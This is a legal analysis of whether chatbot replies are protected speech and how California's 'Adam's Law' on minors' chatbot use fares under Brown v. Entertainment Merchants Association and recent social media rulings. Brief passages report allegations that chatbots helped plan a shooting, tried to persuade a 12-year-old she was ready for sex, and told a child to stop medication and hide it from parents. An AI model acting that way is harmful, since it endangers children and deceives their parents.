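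In another chatbot case, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. She has argued in federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### The argument that nobody is speaking

Scholars and advocates who oppose protection often start from how the technology works. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a *Garcia* brief that LLM outputs lack human intent because statistical methods generate the text. It compared this to U.S. copyright law, which requires a human author. In the law review article *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Peter Salib also argued against protection, reasoning that a system that can produce almost any statement does not communicate any particular message from its developer.

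Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, put the point more bluntly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) quotes him calling the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation". He says a developer sets some rough parameters and the chatbot then operates on its own.

The best argument against denying chatbot output protection is that doing so could give the government too much power. Becca Branum of CDT warned that a state could then require chatbots to recognise only two genders. FIRE asked whether officials could forbid AI systems from criticising them. People can find such laws alarming without thinking that chatbots have beliefs, because the laws would control what millions of people read.

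Opponents of protection can answer this by conceding that courts can strike down a law aimed at expression even when the thing it regulates is not itself speech. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A court could likewise strike down a ban on chatbots that criticise the governor without treating every reply as protected speech. The default limits in Adam's Law, which don't favour any opinion, would then be much easier to defend than the ban.

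John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn go further in *The Post-human First Amendment*, an essay in *National Affairs*. They argue that the founding generation understood free speech as a natural right of human beings, and they would deny it to AI companies and other business corporations. Barthold replies that this would also expose Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* to government control. This is a strong reply to their claim about corporations, but it does not answer the narrower claim that a company can have speech rights without every output of its software counting as its speech.

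Thayer's AFPI paper takes a more practical approach, comparing a chatbot to an interactive search engine and arguing that it is no more a "modern public square" than a child's diary. The argument is meant to distinguish chatbots from social media, where people talk to each other. But the diary is an awkward example, because a state that allowed children to write in their diaries for only two hours a day would be restricting expression.

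Thayer also cites *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) to argue that regulating a platform does not always trigger First Amendment review. But the Supreme Court assumed in that case that the First Amendment applied, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. A court reviewing Adam's Law could do the same without deciding whether a chatbot's replies are speech.

Thayer and FIRE disagree less in practice than their premises suggest. Thayer accepts that a court may find that chatbot rules burden expression. In that case, he expects the court to apply intermediate scrutiny to rules that cover all chatbots. He also advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions. His paper therefore supports parental controls and content-neutral limits much better than it supports a list of things a chatbot may not say.

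Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that decades of internet law had encouraged people to treat everything online as speech. Even speech may be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation, no matter who is speaking, and she noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Barthold is open to part of this argument, since he thinks a state might satisfy strict scrutiny with a rule against chatbots persuading minors to kill themselves. The disagreement is sharper over flattery and affection, which are harder to fit into any unprotected category.

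Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said on a panel in September 2026 that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, and she rejected the idea that either everything or nothing is speech (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy transcript, 2026). Her view fits the precedents better than a single answer for all output, but courts would have to sort developers' choices one at a time.

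### A poem and a declaration of love

Suppose a 12-year-old asks a chatbot for William Blake's "The Tyger", which is out of copyright, and the chatbot recites it. It would be a stretch to call this the developer's speech, since the company trained its model on a huge amount of text that happened to include Blake. The child chose the poem but did not write it, so it is hard to call it the child's speech either. The child's right to receive speech applies more easily. A state could not ban the sale of Blake's poems to children on the ground that printing presses have no rights, and it should not be able to stop a chatbot from reciting them to children on the ground that chatbots have none.

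The poem is therefore a problem for anyone who says that an LLM's output is never protected. They could reply that the chatbot is only passing on a human author's words, whereas new text has no author. But it would be strange for a rule meant to protect access to ideas to cover the chatbot's recital of the poem and not its explanation of what the poem means, which might be more useful to the child.

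Suppose the child says that nobody at school likes her, and the chatbot replies that it loves her. Whether this is the developer's speech depends on how the reply came about. If the company designed an affectionate character, the reply carries out a creative choice, as a line of dialogue does in a game. If the model became affectionate only because the child seemed to want it, Barrett's doubts apply most strongly. The child has a claim to be a co-author if they are making up a love story together, but hardly any if she is just confiding in it.

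The right to receive speech is also harder to apply here, because the reply gives the child no information about the world and may describe a feeling that does not exist. The reply probably doesn't lose First Amendment protection for those reasons. People read novels for their emotional effect, and Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Bloomberg Government that most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative. Falsehood alone doesn't remove protection either, since the Supreme Court has protected lies about military honours.

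Still, an audience knows that an actor playing Romeo is not in love with them, while a lonely child may believe a chatbot that says it loves her. Bergman rejects the idea that minors have a constitutional right to what he calls sexual grooming by a machine. This is a strong objection, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's words are not speech. An adult who told the child he loved her to groom her would be speaking, and the state could still punish him. A court could likewise accept FIRE's first premise and uphold the rule against simulated romance, if California justified it.

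## What Brown decided and how far it reaches chatbots

FIRE relies on the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) to argue that courts should apply strict scrutiny to Adam's Law. The ruling strongly supports FIRE on the rights of minors and the role of parents, but it offers much less support for treating a time limit on chatbots like a ban on violent games.

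### The 2005 law and the vote

California's Assembly Bill 1179, passed in 2005, prohibited the sale or rental of "violent video games" to anyone under 18. A game could qualify only if the player's options included killing, maiming, dismembering or sexually assaulting an image of a human being. It also had to meet three conditions:

- a reasonable person would find that the game as a whole appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors;
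- it was patently offensive by community standards of what is suitable for minors;
- the violence left the game as a whole without serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors.

The law required an "18" label on the packaging and set a civil fine of up to $1,000 per violation. Minors could still play the games, and a parent, grandparent, aunt, uncle or guardian could supply one. The law did not say how a shop should check that relationship.

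Trade associations for the video game and software industries sued before the state could enforce the law. A federal trial court permanently blocked it in 2007, the Ninth Circuit agreed, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ruling by seven votes to two. But only five justices endorsed the reasoning FIRE relies on. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the majority opinion, which Justices Kennedy, Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan joined. Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts voted against the law on a narrower ground, and Clarence Thomas and Stephen Breyer dissented. Scalia, Kennedy and Ginsburg have since left the Court, but a five-justice opinion still binds every lower court.

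### Why minors have a right to violent games

Scalia began with the premise that video games are expression, which California had conceded. They communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. He added that the basic principles of free speech do not change when a new medium appears. FIRE has made the same argument about chatbots, placing AI in a line of expressive technologies that started with the printing press. But because nobody in *Brown* disputed that the games were speech, the ruling does not settle whether a chatbot's replies are speech.

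California mainly argued that it could treat extreme violence as it treats obscenity. It relied on *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), in which a man had sold "girlie magazines" to a 16-year-old. The magazines were legal for adults, but New York prohibited their sale to minors if they appealed predominantly to minors' prurient interest, offended adult standards of what is suitable for minors, and had no redeeming social importance for them. The Supreme Court upheld the law. Because obscenity has no First Amendment protection, the Court required only that New York's belief in the harm "was not irrational".

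California had modelled its video game law on the New York law upheld in *Ginsberg* and hoped for the same lenient test. The majority refused to apply it, saying that obscenity covers only sexual conduct and that *Ginsberg* had only let a state adjust that existing category for children. California wanted a new category of speech that would be unprotected only when addressed to minors, and the Court had ruled out new categories a year earlier in *Stevens*, the animal cruelty case.

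Under the majority's reasoning, California could get around this only by showing a long American tradition of keeping violent material from children, and Scalia found none. He noted that Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven, and that schools assign *Lord of the Flies*, in which boys murder another boy. Adults had blamed dime novels for juvenile crime, then films, radio dramas and comic books. One psychiatrist told a Senate committee that Superman comics were harming children's ethical development. The majority saw California's law as the latest in a long series of failed attempts to keep violent entertainment from children.

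The other precedent behind *Brown* is *Erznoznik v. Jacksonville* (1975). The Florida city had banned drive-in cinemas from showing films with nudity on screens visible from the street, and it defended the ban partly as a way to protect children. The Court struck it down. It said minors have "a significant measure" of First Amendment protection, and a government may keep protected material from them only in "relatively narrow and well-defined circumstances". The Court also said a government may not suppress speech merely because legislators think it unsuitable for the young.

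*Ginsberg* therefore lets a state stop a 14-year-old from buying pornography, but *Erznoznik* prevents it from stopping the same teenager from buying a gruesome war memoir. That limit supports FIRE's second premise, that minors have a right to receive speech. Among the output rules in Adam's Law, California can rely on *Ginsberg* to defend the rule against obscene material but not the rule against excessive praise, because flattery isn't obscenity.

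California also argued that games are different because they are interactive. Scalia answered that children had been choosing how stories unfold since at least 1969, when readers of *The Adventures of You: Sugarcane Island* could decide the plot by choosing which page to turn to. The majority considered taking part in the violence on screen a difference of degree. Scalia quoted Richard Posner, an appeals court judge, who had written that all literature is interactive because a good story makes readers judge the characters and quarrel with them.

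### Why the law failed strict scrutiny

Because the 2005 law restricted games based on their content, the majority applied strict scrutiny. California had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. The state admitted it could not prove a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that the legislature could predict one from competing studies. It cited *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television. Scalia replied that *Turner* involved a content-neutral law and intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous evidence isn't enough.

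This passage could hurt FIRE's case. If a court finds that the time limits in Adam's Law are content-neutral, California can ask it to defer to the legislature's predictions, which the Supreme Court refused to do in *Brown*.

California's evidence in *Brown* was weak. It came mainly from research by the psychologist Craig Anderson. Most of the research showed only correlation, and the effects were small. Children who had just played a violent game made louder noises for a few minutes than children who had played a nonviolent one. In one study, they were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that violent games had about the same effect as violence on television, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effects.

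That comparison led the majority to object next that the law covered too little. If cartoons were as harmful as games, restricting only games made no sense and suggested that California disliked one kind of speaker. The law also let a child have the most violent games if one relative approved.

The law also covered too much, because it applied to children whose parents didn't object to the games. The industry's voluntary age ratings already helped parents who did object. Breyer pointed out that about 20% of under-17s could still buy games rated for mature players. The majority answered that the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point", and noted that about 18% of retailers sold alcohol to underage customers even though that had long been illegal.

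### Parental permission

A footnote in the majority opinion contains some of the best support for FIRE's objections. Thomas had argued in dissent that parents traditionally controlled what their children heard. Scalia agreed and accepted that a state could probably help parents enforce their own decisions, such as by requiring a concert promoter to turn away teenagers whose parents had told the promoter they were not allowed to attend.

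But he did not think a state could exclude every minor and leave parents to make exceptions. Otherwise, the state could make it a crime to admit a 17-year-old to a political rally or a church without a parent's written consent. He wrote that such laws "impose governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto".

The default limits in Adam's Law fit that description fairly well. The state chose one hour per session, and that limit applies to the child unless a parent acts. A law closer to the concert example would require the operator to enforce a one-hour limit when a parent asks for one.

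The footnote may also support FIRE's fourth premise, that *Brown* requires strict scrutiny of this law. Scalia's objection to the rally and church laws did not depend on what the speaker or preacher would say, so FIRE could argue that a rule requiring a parent's permission must satisfy strict scrutiny even if it is content-neutral. This is an inference from the footnote, and the state has good answers to it. The law in *Brown* was content-based, so the majority did not need to decide how to treat a content-neutral permission rule. Scalia's examples also singled out politics and religion and excluded the minor completely, while Adam's Law requires no permission for a child's first two hours a day with a chatbot.

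Courts are now hearing similar arguments about social media. In *Meta v. Bonta*, the EFF is opposing SB 976, a California law that requires teenagers to get their parents' permission before platforms may recommend other users' posts to them. The EFF argues that the law violates the teenagers' own rights (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). But a judge had already refused to block the law in August, on the ground that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). If the feed is not speech, requiring permission for it does not restrict speech, and Scalia's footnote is irrelevant.

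Ohio also won in June 2026, when the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sided with the state on its law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a hostile collection of posts on such cases, Masnick and Gellis attribute the result to a moral panic. These rulings can't overturn *Brown*, but they make it risky for FIRE to assume that judges will treat every restriction on minors like the video game law.

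### The other three opinions

Alito thought the 2005 law was too vague. Shops and game makers had to work out what counted as a "deviant or morbid interest" in violence. He saw no shared standard to guide them, since ordinary entertainment for children is full of killing. Obscenity laws can refer to community standards because people have long experience with them. He also objected that the law did not distinguish between small children and teenagers who were nearly adults.

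A challenger could make a similar argument about the rule in Adam's Law against praise "disproportionate to the context". The new law treats older teenagers differently in a few places, such as the memory rules, but its time limits are the same for a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old unless a parent changes them.

Alito also criticised the majority for being too confident about new technology. He warned judges not to assume that it is the same as "some older thing with which we are familiar", and said that legislators might understand its effects better. He compared reading the scene in *Crime and Punishment* in which Raskolnikov kills a pawnbroker with an axe to playing it in a video game. The player's character has the player's own face, and the player chooses to kill her, swings the axe and hears it land. Even the International Game Developers Association, which wanted the law struck down,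 had told the Court that games were "far more concretely interactive" than literature.

This helps California, because a chatbot that replies to a child by name is even less like a novel than the video games of 2011 were. But Alito declined to decide whether a better drafted law would survive. The state can cite his opinion to argue that courts should be cautious, but the opinion doesn't provide a test that Adam's Law would clearly pass.

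Thomas would have upheld the 2005 law on historical grounds. He described the authority of Puritan fathers, John Locke's advice on education, and Thomas Jefferson's instruction to his daughter to report which books she was reading. He concluded that the founding generation would not have recognised any right to speak to children without going through their parents. In support, he cited a brief by Common Sense Media, which later sponsored AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed. The majority replied that it knew of no state or federal case that supported Thomas's view.

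If courts adopted his view, the default limits would be safe, since they restrict only what a chatbot may do without a parent's approval. The output rules are harder to defend this way. Suppose a father links his account and agrees to let his 17-year-old daughter write romantic dialogue with a chatbot. The chatbot is no longer bypassing him, but the operator must still take reasonable measures to stop it from simulating romantic interest in her.

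Breyer agreed with the majority that games are protected and that a strict standard applies, but he wanted to weigh the harm to speech against the benefit to children. He considered the harm modest because a minor needed only a parent's help to get a game. He would also have deferred to the legislature on the disputed science, since medical associations had warned that interactive violence might be worse for children than violence on television. He doubted that technical controls would protect children instead, noting that a YouTube guide to bypassing the Xbox's controls had more than 47,000 views.

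He argued that *Brown* was inconsistent with *Ginsberg*, which lets a state stop a 13-year-old boy from buying a magazine with a picture of a nude woman. Under *Brown*, he said, unless the woman in a video game is topless, the state can't stop the same boy from buying a game in which he ties her up, tortures her and kills her.

Breyer's dissent has the best defence of the default limits among the four opinions. He called the 2005 law "a default rule" that left the final decision to parents, and he saw no contradiction in a state both protecting children and respecting their parents' wishes. California's problem is that the majority rejected this argument, at least for a content-based law.

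### How the two laws compare

The 2005 law and Adam's Law both restrict what companies may offer to under-18s and give parents a way around the restriction. Some of the differences between the laws favour FIRE's case, and others favour California's.

| Feature | 2005 video game law | Adam's Law | Who benefits from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Violent content in video games | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, plus a list of forbidden outputs | The state on the default limits; FIRE gains little on the output rules, which resemble the 2005 law |
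| Restriction | No sale or rental to a minor | Limits on time and features that a parent can lift | Mostly the state |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 | $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation | FIRE |
| Medium | A finished game | A system that writes new replies to one child | Each side on different points |
| Claimed harm | Aggression | Suicide, self-harm, sexual exploitation and emotional dependence | Mostly the state |

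#### The target

Under the 2005 law, a shop could sell a ten-year-old a racing game but not one about dismembering people, whereas the time limits in Adam's Law apply regardless of what a conversation is about. This difference helps the state more than any other, because it may mean the default limits don't face strict scrutiny.

Two recent appeals court rulings support the state. In November 2025, the Eleventh Circuit considered a Florida law that denies minors certain "addictive" features of social media. Goldman's *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* quotes the court's conclusion that the law probably raises a First Amendment issue by singling out expressive activity, but is probably content-neutral. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's Age-Appropriate Design Act, which regulates online services that children are likely to use. It found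 that the trade group NetChoice was unlikely to succeed in its First Amendment challenge to the act's definition of covered businesses, according to *9th Circ. Partially Lifts Block On Calif. Kids' Privacy Law* (Grande, 2026). That ruling binds trial courts in California, though the act defines its targets differently from Adam's Law.

FIRE might answer that the majority in *Brown* criticised California for singling out one medium, and that Adam's Law does the same by limiting chatbots and leaving television alone. But the majority made this criticism after it had decided to apply strict scrutiny, and used it as evidence that the law fit its purpose poorly, not as a reason for choosing that test.

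The output rules are much more like the 2005 law because they depend on what a chatbot's reply says, so FIRE's argument from *Brown* is strongest against them.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an early analysis of a March draft, discusses the First Amendment mainly in connection with notices and advertising, and does not mention *Brown* in that discussion.

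#### The restriction and the penalty

If the 2005 law had taken effect, a 15-year-old whose parents took no interest in video games could not have bought a covered game. Adam's Law lets the same teenager use a chatbot for two hours a day without asking anyone. This difference helps the state because intermediate scrutiny depends heavily on how much speech a law burdens, and the default limits leave a child with far more access than a ban on sales to minors does.

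FIRE can still use the majority's complaint that the 2005 law covered both too much and too little. If more than an hour with a chatbot is dangerous, letting any parent lift the limit is odd. The majority said that the 2005 law's exception for relatives "is not how one addresses a serious social problem". If the limit is instead meant to help parents, it covers too much, because it also applies to children whose parents don't want it but have never linked an account.

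California's best answer is that Adam's Law lets parents control the time limits but not switch off the output rules, so the state has not left the rule against encouraging self-harm to a relative's discretion. This answer works well for that rule but less well for the rule on flattery, where the state overrides parents to prevent a much smaller danger.

Adam's Law only partly fixes the weak check on relatives that the Brown majority ridiculed. A parent has to link an account to change the settings, but the enacted text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, does not specify how an operator should confirm that the person is a parent, so an older brother might be able to change them instead.

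The difference in penalties strengthens FIRE's argument. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of Adam's Law and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost an operator $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm from certain violations can also sue for damages. Liability this large gives an operator a strong reason to exclude children or make its chatbot refuse their harmless requests.

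The majority in *Brown* did not separately discuss the 2005 law's "18" label, so the decision offers little guidance on when a state may make an operator tell a child that a chatbot is an AI, as Adam's Law does.

#### The medium

In 2011, video game makers wrote a game's dialogue and decided what players could do before anyone bought it. A chatbot composes its reply after a child types a message, and two children asking for help with the same problem may get different answers. FIRE can argue that this is just more interactivity, which the Brown majority treated as a matter of degree. It can also argue that chatbot users have a stronger claim than players did, because a child writing to a chatbot is speaking as well as receiving speech.

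The state can reply that a chatbot, unlike the fictional characters Posner describes readers quarreling with, can answer a child. It can agree that her parents don't understand her and suggest that she come back tomorrow. The majority in *Brown* never considered a product that talks to a particular child about her own life. Speech doesn't lose First Amendment protection because it is addressed to one child, as a letter might be, but this difference gives courts a reason not to assume that everything in *Brown* applies to chatbots.

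In *Brown*, the industry's rating board could examine a game before it went on sale and tell parents what was in it. A board could test a chatbot on sample conversations and publish a rating, but parents would learn less from it because the board could not review the conversations their children would later have. This helps California argue that voluntary ratings would not be enough as an alternative to regulation, although FIRE could still propose parental controls that are off until a parent turns them on.

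#### The claimed harm

The harm alleged in *Brown* was that violent games made children more aggressive, whereas the sponsors of Adam's Law point to children who died. According to the California Senate press release, the law aims to ensure that no child again dies as the result of a chatbot. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also cites a letter in which the attorneys general of more than 40 states and territories describe conversations that parents had reported. In one, a chatbot posing as a 21-year-old tried to persuade a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex. Another chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the child's parents.

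These allegations help the state because they describe particular children and particular words, so it does not have to infer the danger from a word-completion test. States have also long punished people for some of the conduct, such as sexual grooming. The history of fairy tales and comic books that counted against California in *Brown* has no obvious equivalent here, because Americans have never regarded encouraging a child to commit suicide as ordinary entertainment.

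The time limits address a less definite harm, dependence on chatbots, which is closer to the gradual psychological effects that Anderson studied. The committee's analysis acknowledges that the full effects of children turning to AI in place of human connection "are unknown". Under the strict scrutiny applied in *Brown*, FIRE could quote that sentence against the state, which would have to bear the uncertainty, whereas intermediate scrutiny would let the legislature act on a reasonable prediction.

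## Time limits, switched-off features and age checks

FIRE's third premise is that Adam's Law restricts minors' access to chatbots. The default limits and age checks fit this premise best. The default limits apply to every child without a linked parent account, whatever the child wants to talk about, and the age checks affect adults as well. The output rules affect only some conversations.

### A day under the default limits

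Rosa, a hypothetical 15-year-old in Fresno, is using a general-purpose chatbot in October 2027 whose operator allows child users. Her parents have never linked an account, so all four default limits apply to her.

She has a chemistry test this week. In the spring she set the chatbot to send her a practice question every morning, but push notifications are now off, so the questions no longer arrive. She can still open the app and ask for one.

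At four o'clock Rosa goes back to a history essay she planned with the chatbot the day before. The chatbot no longer has the plan, so she finds her outline and pastes it in. The enacted text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, lets an operator keep information that enables "user preferences", including educational settings. The chatbot can therefore still explain things at a tenth-grade level, but it can't use what Rosa argued yesterday. The statute expressly permits operators to store and resume old conversations only for users aged 16 and 17, so a cautious operator probably wouldn't offer her that feature.

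Rosa's session ends at five, in the middle of a paragraph. The limit is one hour for a "single continuous usage session", but the statute doesn't specify how long a child must stay away before starting another, so one operator might let Rosa back in after a minute and another after half an hour. It is also unclear whether the new session may use information from the old one. If the operator treats the two sessions as separate conversations, the memory rule means she has to paste everything in again.

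Rosa has already used the chatbot for an hour of homework when they start taking turns writing a story about a lighthouse keeper. An hour later she reaches her two-hour daily limit, and the chatbot locks her out until tomorrow. The limit also covers the operator's other characters. She can finish the story herself or, if she copied it in time, continue it with another company's chatbot.

FIRE's premise is plainly true of the two time limits, which stop Rosa from both reading and writing. The memory rule makes the conversation worse and uses up some of her two hours, but it doesn't keep her out. The ban on notifications hardly limits her access, since she can get the same question by asking for it. It restricts what the operator may send her unprompted, so the operator would have more reason than she would to object.

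A parent could lift all four limits, and the operator must promote its parental controls with reminders and tutorials, but these won't help Rosa if her parents ignore them.

School use may count too, because the statute's exemption for colleges doesn't extend to high schools. If Rosa's history teacher has the class use the same company's chatbot for 40 minutes, those minutes could count toward her two-hour limit.

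### Whether the limits are content-based

The time limits are the same whatever topic a user discusses with the chatbot. A challenger seeking strict scrutiny therefore has to focus on which chatbots the limits cover. Eichen and Leong quote the statute as covering those "capable of meeting a user's social needs".

A chatbot meets social needs mainly with words, so a challenger can argue that the definition sorts chatbots by what they are able to say. An algebra tutor that answers every personal remark by returning to the equation would probably escape the limits, but one that also asks how a student's day went and remembers the answer might be covered. An operator could avoid the law by removing only the friendly conversation, which suggests that the law targets a kind of speech.

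The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). It accepted that a law that sorts speech by function or purpose can be content-based if the function is a proxy for subject matter. "Meeting social needs" describes a function, and a challenger would argue that it is a proxy for conversation about feelings, friendship and daily life.

The exemptions help the challenger more. SB 243, the source of the definition, exempts a video game character only if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. To decide whether a character is exempt, a court has to consider which subjects the character can discuss, which is very close to the usual description of a content-based law.

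California can answer that the definition concerns what a product can do, not what anybody says. Similarly, a state might require any venue with a bar to close at midnight, and the rule wouldn't regulate music just because bands play there. *City of Austin* also supports the state. Austin had restricted digital signs that advertised something located elsewhere, and the Court held that the rule was content-neutral because it depended on location, even though an official had to read a sign to apply it.

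FIRE has the better argument about video games, though the state has the better one about the definition as a whole. But winning on video games might not help FIRE much. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court found that a federal ban on robocalls to mobile phones was content-based because it exempted calls to collect government debts. The Court struck down the exemption and kept the ban. The same remedy here would keep Rosa's time limits and extend them to the wizard.

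Even if a court found the limits content-neutral, it would still have to address FIRE's other argument, that the Supreme Court in *Brown* condemned rules that apply unless a parent vetoes them.

### California's social media law

The closest California precedent concerns SB 976, a 2024 law on "addictive" social media. Unless a parent consents, a covered service may not use information about a minor to choose what to show them. It must also hide the number of likes on posts in the minor's feed and keep the minor's account private, so that only connected users can see or reply to their posts. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued to block the law.

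The trial court left most of the law in place. The Ninth Circuit ruled on the appeal in September 2025 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, where Judge Ryan Nelson considered each provision separately and reached different results.

He found the private-account rule content-neutral because it applied to any message a minor might post, and the rule survived intermediate scrutiny. The court reasoned that a minor who can't seek approval from a worldwide audience is likely to spend less time on the service and form fewer habits around it. The rule covered some minors who didn't need it, but intermediate scrutiny doesn't require a perfect fit.

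The rule on likes barred platforms from telling a minor how many people had reacted to a post, though they could still show the post and presumably reveal that others had reacted. Nelson held that the rule was content-based because it depended on what the platform's description would communicate. It failed strict scrutiny because California could instead have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters, or taught parents and children how to use them.

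The time limits in Adam's Law look much more like the private-account rule. They apply to any message, a parent can lift them, and California would defend them as a way to reduce habit-forming use and time spent on chatbots. But they restrict minors more, because a minor with a private account can still post to friends all evening, while Rosa can't write to her chatbot after two hours.

The memory rule is harder to classify. FIRE could compare it with the rule on likes, because it stops a chatbot from communicating one kind of fact, what Rosa told it before. The state could reply that the chatbot may discuss anything she chooses to repeat, so the rule restricts where the chatbot gets the information, not what it says about it. Under the rule on likes, by contrast, the platform could not give the number at all.

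Nelson also rejected NetChoice's argument that SB 976's focus on social media made it content-based. He treated "social media" as shorthand for a wider group, since SB 976 covers any service with a personalised feed as a significant part of what it offers, whether or not people use the service to socialise. Adam's Law covers only chatbots that can meet social needs, so FIRE could accept the SB 976 ruling and still argue that its definition is different.

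The ruling's reasoning on exemptions could help either side. SB 976 excludes services where users only buy, sell or review things. Nelson called it "a close question" whether this exclusion made the law content-based, but decided it didn't because courts have long allowed laws to treat commercial solicitation separately. California could use that reasoning to defend its chatbot law's exemption for customer service bots, but the reasoning doesn't obviously cover a game character that loses its exemption by talking about mental health.

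SB 976 also barred notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. and during school hours unless a parent agreed, according to Neowin's *Huge win for California parents as Judge allows ban on "addictive feeds"*. The trial court blocked that restriction, and California didn't appeal. Adam's Law turns push notifications off at all hours, so the state would be defending a broader restriction than the one already blocked. However, no appeals court has reviewed the trial court's decision on notifications.

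### Personalised feeds and the missing speaker

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the restriction on personalised feeds was constitutional. Nelson said that an algorithm that carries out human editorial directions is more likely to be expressive, while one that just gives users what they appear to want probably isn't. NetChoice hadn't provided enough information about its members' algorithms to show whether each one was expressive, so the companies would have to come forward themselves.

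Meta sued in November 2025. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), it told the court that it did "not bring this complaint lightly" and cited the Ninth Circuit's requirement that it participate. Google and TikTok filed parallel cases. Judge Edward Davila, who had also heard NetChoice's case, denied all three companies a preliminary injunction on 5 August 2026.

Davila held that the companies had not shown that their feeds "convey an expressive message or reflect human editorial judgment", according to MLex's *Meta, TikTok, Google denied injunction against Calif. social-media addiction law* (2026). He wrote that the companies were "merely relying on predictive modelling" of what would keep users engaged, so they were not deciding what was interesting (Swift, *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law*, 2026). On this view, the feeds provisions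 don't restrict the companies' speech, so neither strict nor intermediate scrutiny applies.

Later in August he also declined to block the provisions during the appeal, because the companies had not shown that complying in the meantime would cause them irreparable harm (MLex, 2026, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*). The companies have since sued over AB 1709, a separate California law for under-16s (Bonk, 2026, *Google, Meta and TikTok are all suing California to block social media*).

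Davila's reasoning could support the memory rule in Adam's Law. If tailoring a feed to what a teenager watched last week expresses nothing, a court might take the same view of tailoring a chatbot's reply to what Rosa wrote last week. But a chatbot uses that history to write new sentences, and Nelson called AI "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own" in his opinion, so a ruling on feeds may not settle the matter.

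That reasoning supports the time limits much less. Even if the chatbot is only a mirror, Rosa is speaking when she writes her half of the story, and the limit stops her. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights, Users' Interests*, Calvert criticised Davila's decision partly because minors lose an efficient way to find lawful content they seem to enjoy. According to Mackey, the EFF, CDT and the Wikimedia Foundation also rely on teenagers' own rights in their brief in the appeal. If the Ninth Circuit accepts that argument, FIRE will have a precedent that doesn't depend on whether a company's algorithm is speech.

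### Ohio's win and the rulings against other states

Ohio's law goes further than either California statute. A social media company must get a parent's verifiable consent before it contracts with a child under 16, which in practice means before the child opens an account. Without consent, the company must deny access. Fines can reach $1,000 a day at first and $10,000 a day after 90 days. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to reverse a ruling that had blocked the law.

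The result in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) helps California less than it seems to, because all three judges wrote separately and only one found that the law satisfied the First Amendment.

Judge Eric Clay held that Ohio's law was content-based. Officials deciding whether a site is likely to attract children may consider its subject matter, its music and whether it features celebrities who appeal to children. The law also exempts sites where users only comment on stories from established news outlets. Clay applied strict scrutiny and found that the law survived. He wrote that Ohio had better evidence of harm than California had in *Brown*, and that it was not restricting which ideas children could encounter. He also thought that involving a parent would itself reduce the danger, because the danger came from children using these services unsupervised.

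Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio without deciding whether the law was constitutional, because she thought NetChoice had not done the work needed to support a facial challenge. But she wrote that she seriously questioned whether strict scrutiny was appropriate.

Judge Kevin Ritz, dissenting, agreed with Clay that the law was content-based but disagreed with the rest of his analysis. Once a parent consents, the child can scroll all night, and Ritz could not see how such a consent requirement would prevent poor sleep or depression. He compared it to the exception for relatives that the *Brown* majority had ridiculed.

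So two of the three judges applied strict scrutiny to a law whose main rule doesn't depend on what a child reads or posts. They did so because of how the law defined the companies it covered and exempted others, and a challenger would make the same argument against Adam's Law. Clay's reason for upholding the Ohio law also doesn't fit the default limits well. Ohio required a parent to take part before a child could begin, whereas Rosa gets two unsupervised hours if her parents do nothing. California would have to argue that the cap itself protects her.

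In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert called the decision an unusual setback for NetChoice. Ritz cites rulings from Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana and Utah that treated similar laws as content-based. The Utah ruling helps FIRE most. Utah had ordered platforms to turn off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications for minors. A federal court blocked the law in 2024, reasoning that a definition built around social interaction separates social speech from other speech. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument for SB 976, but Adam's Law is more vulnerable to it because of the law's "social needs" test.

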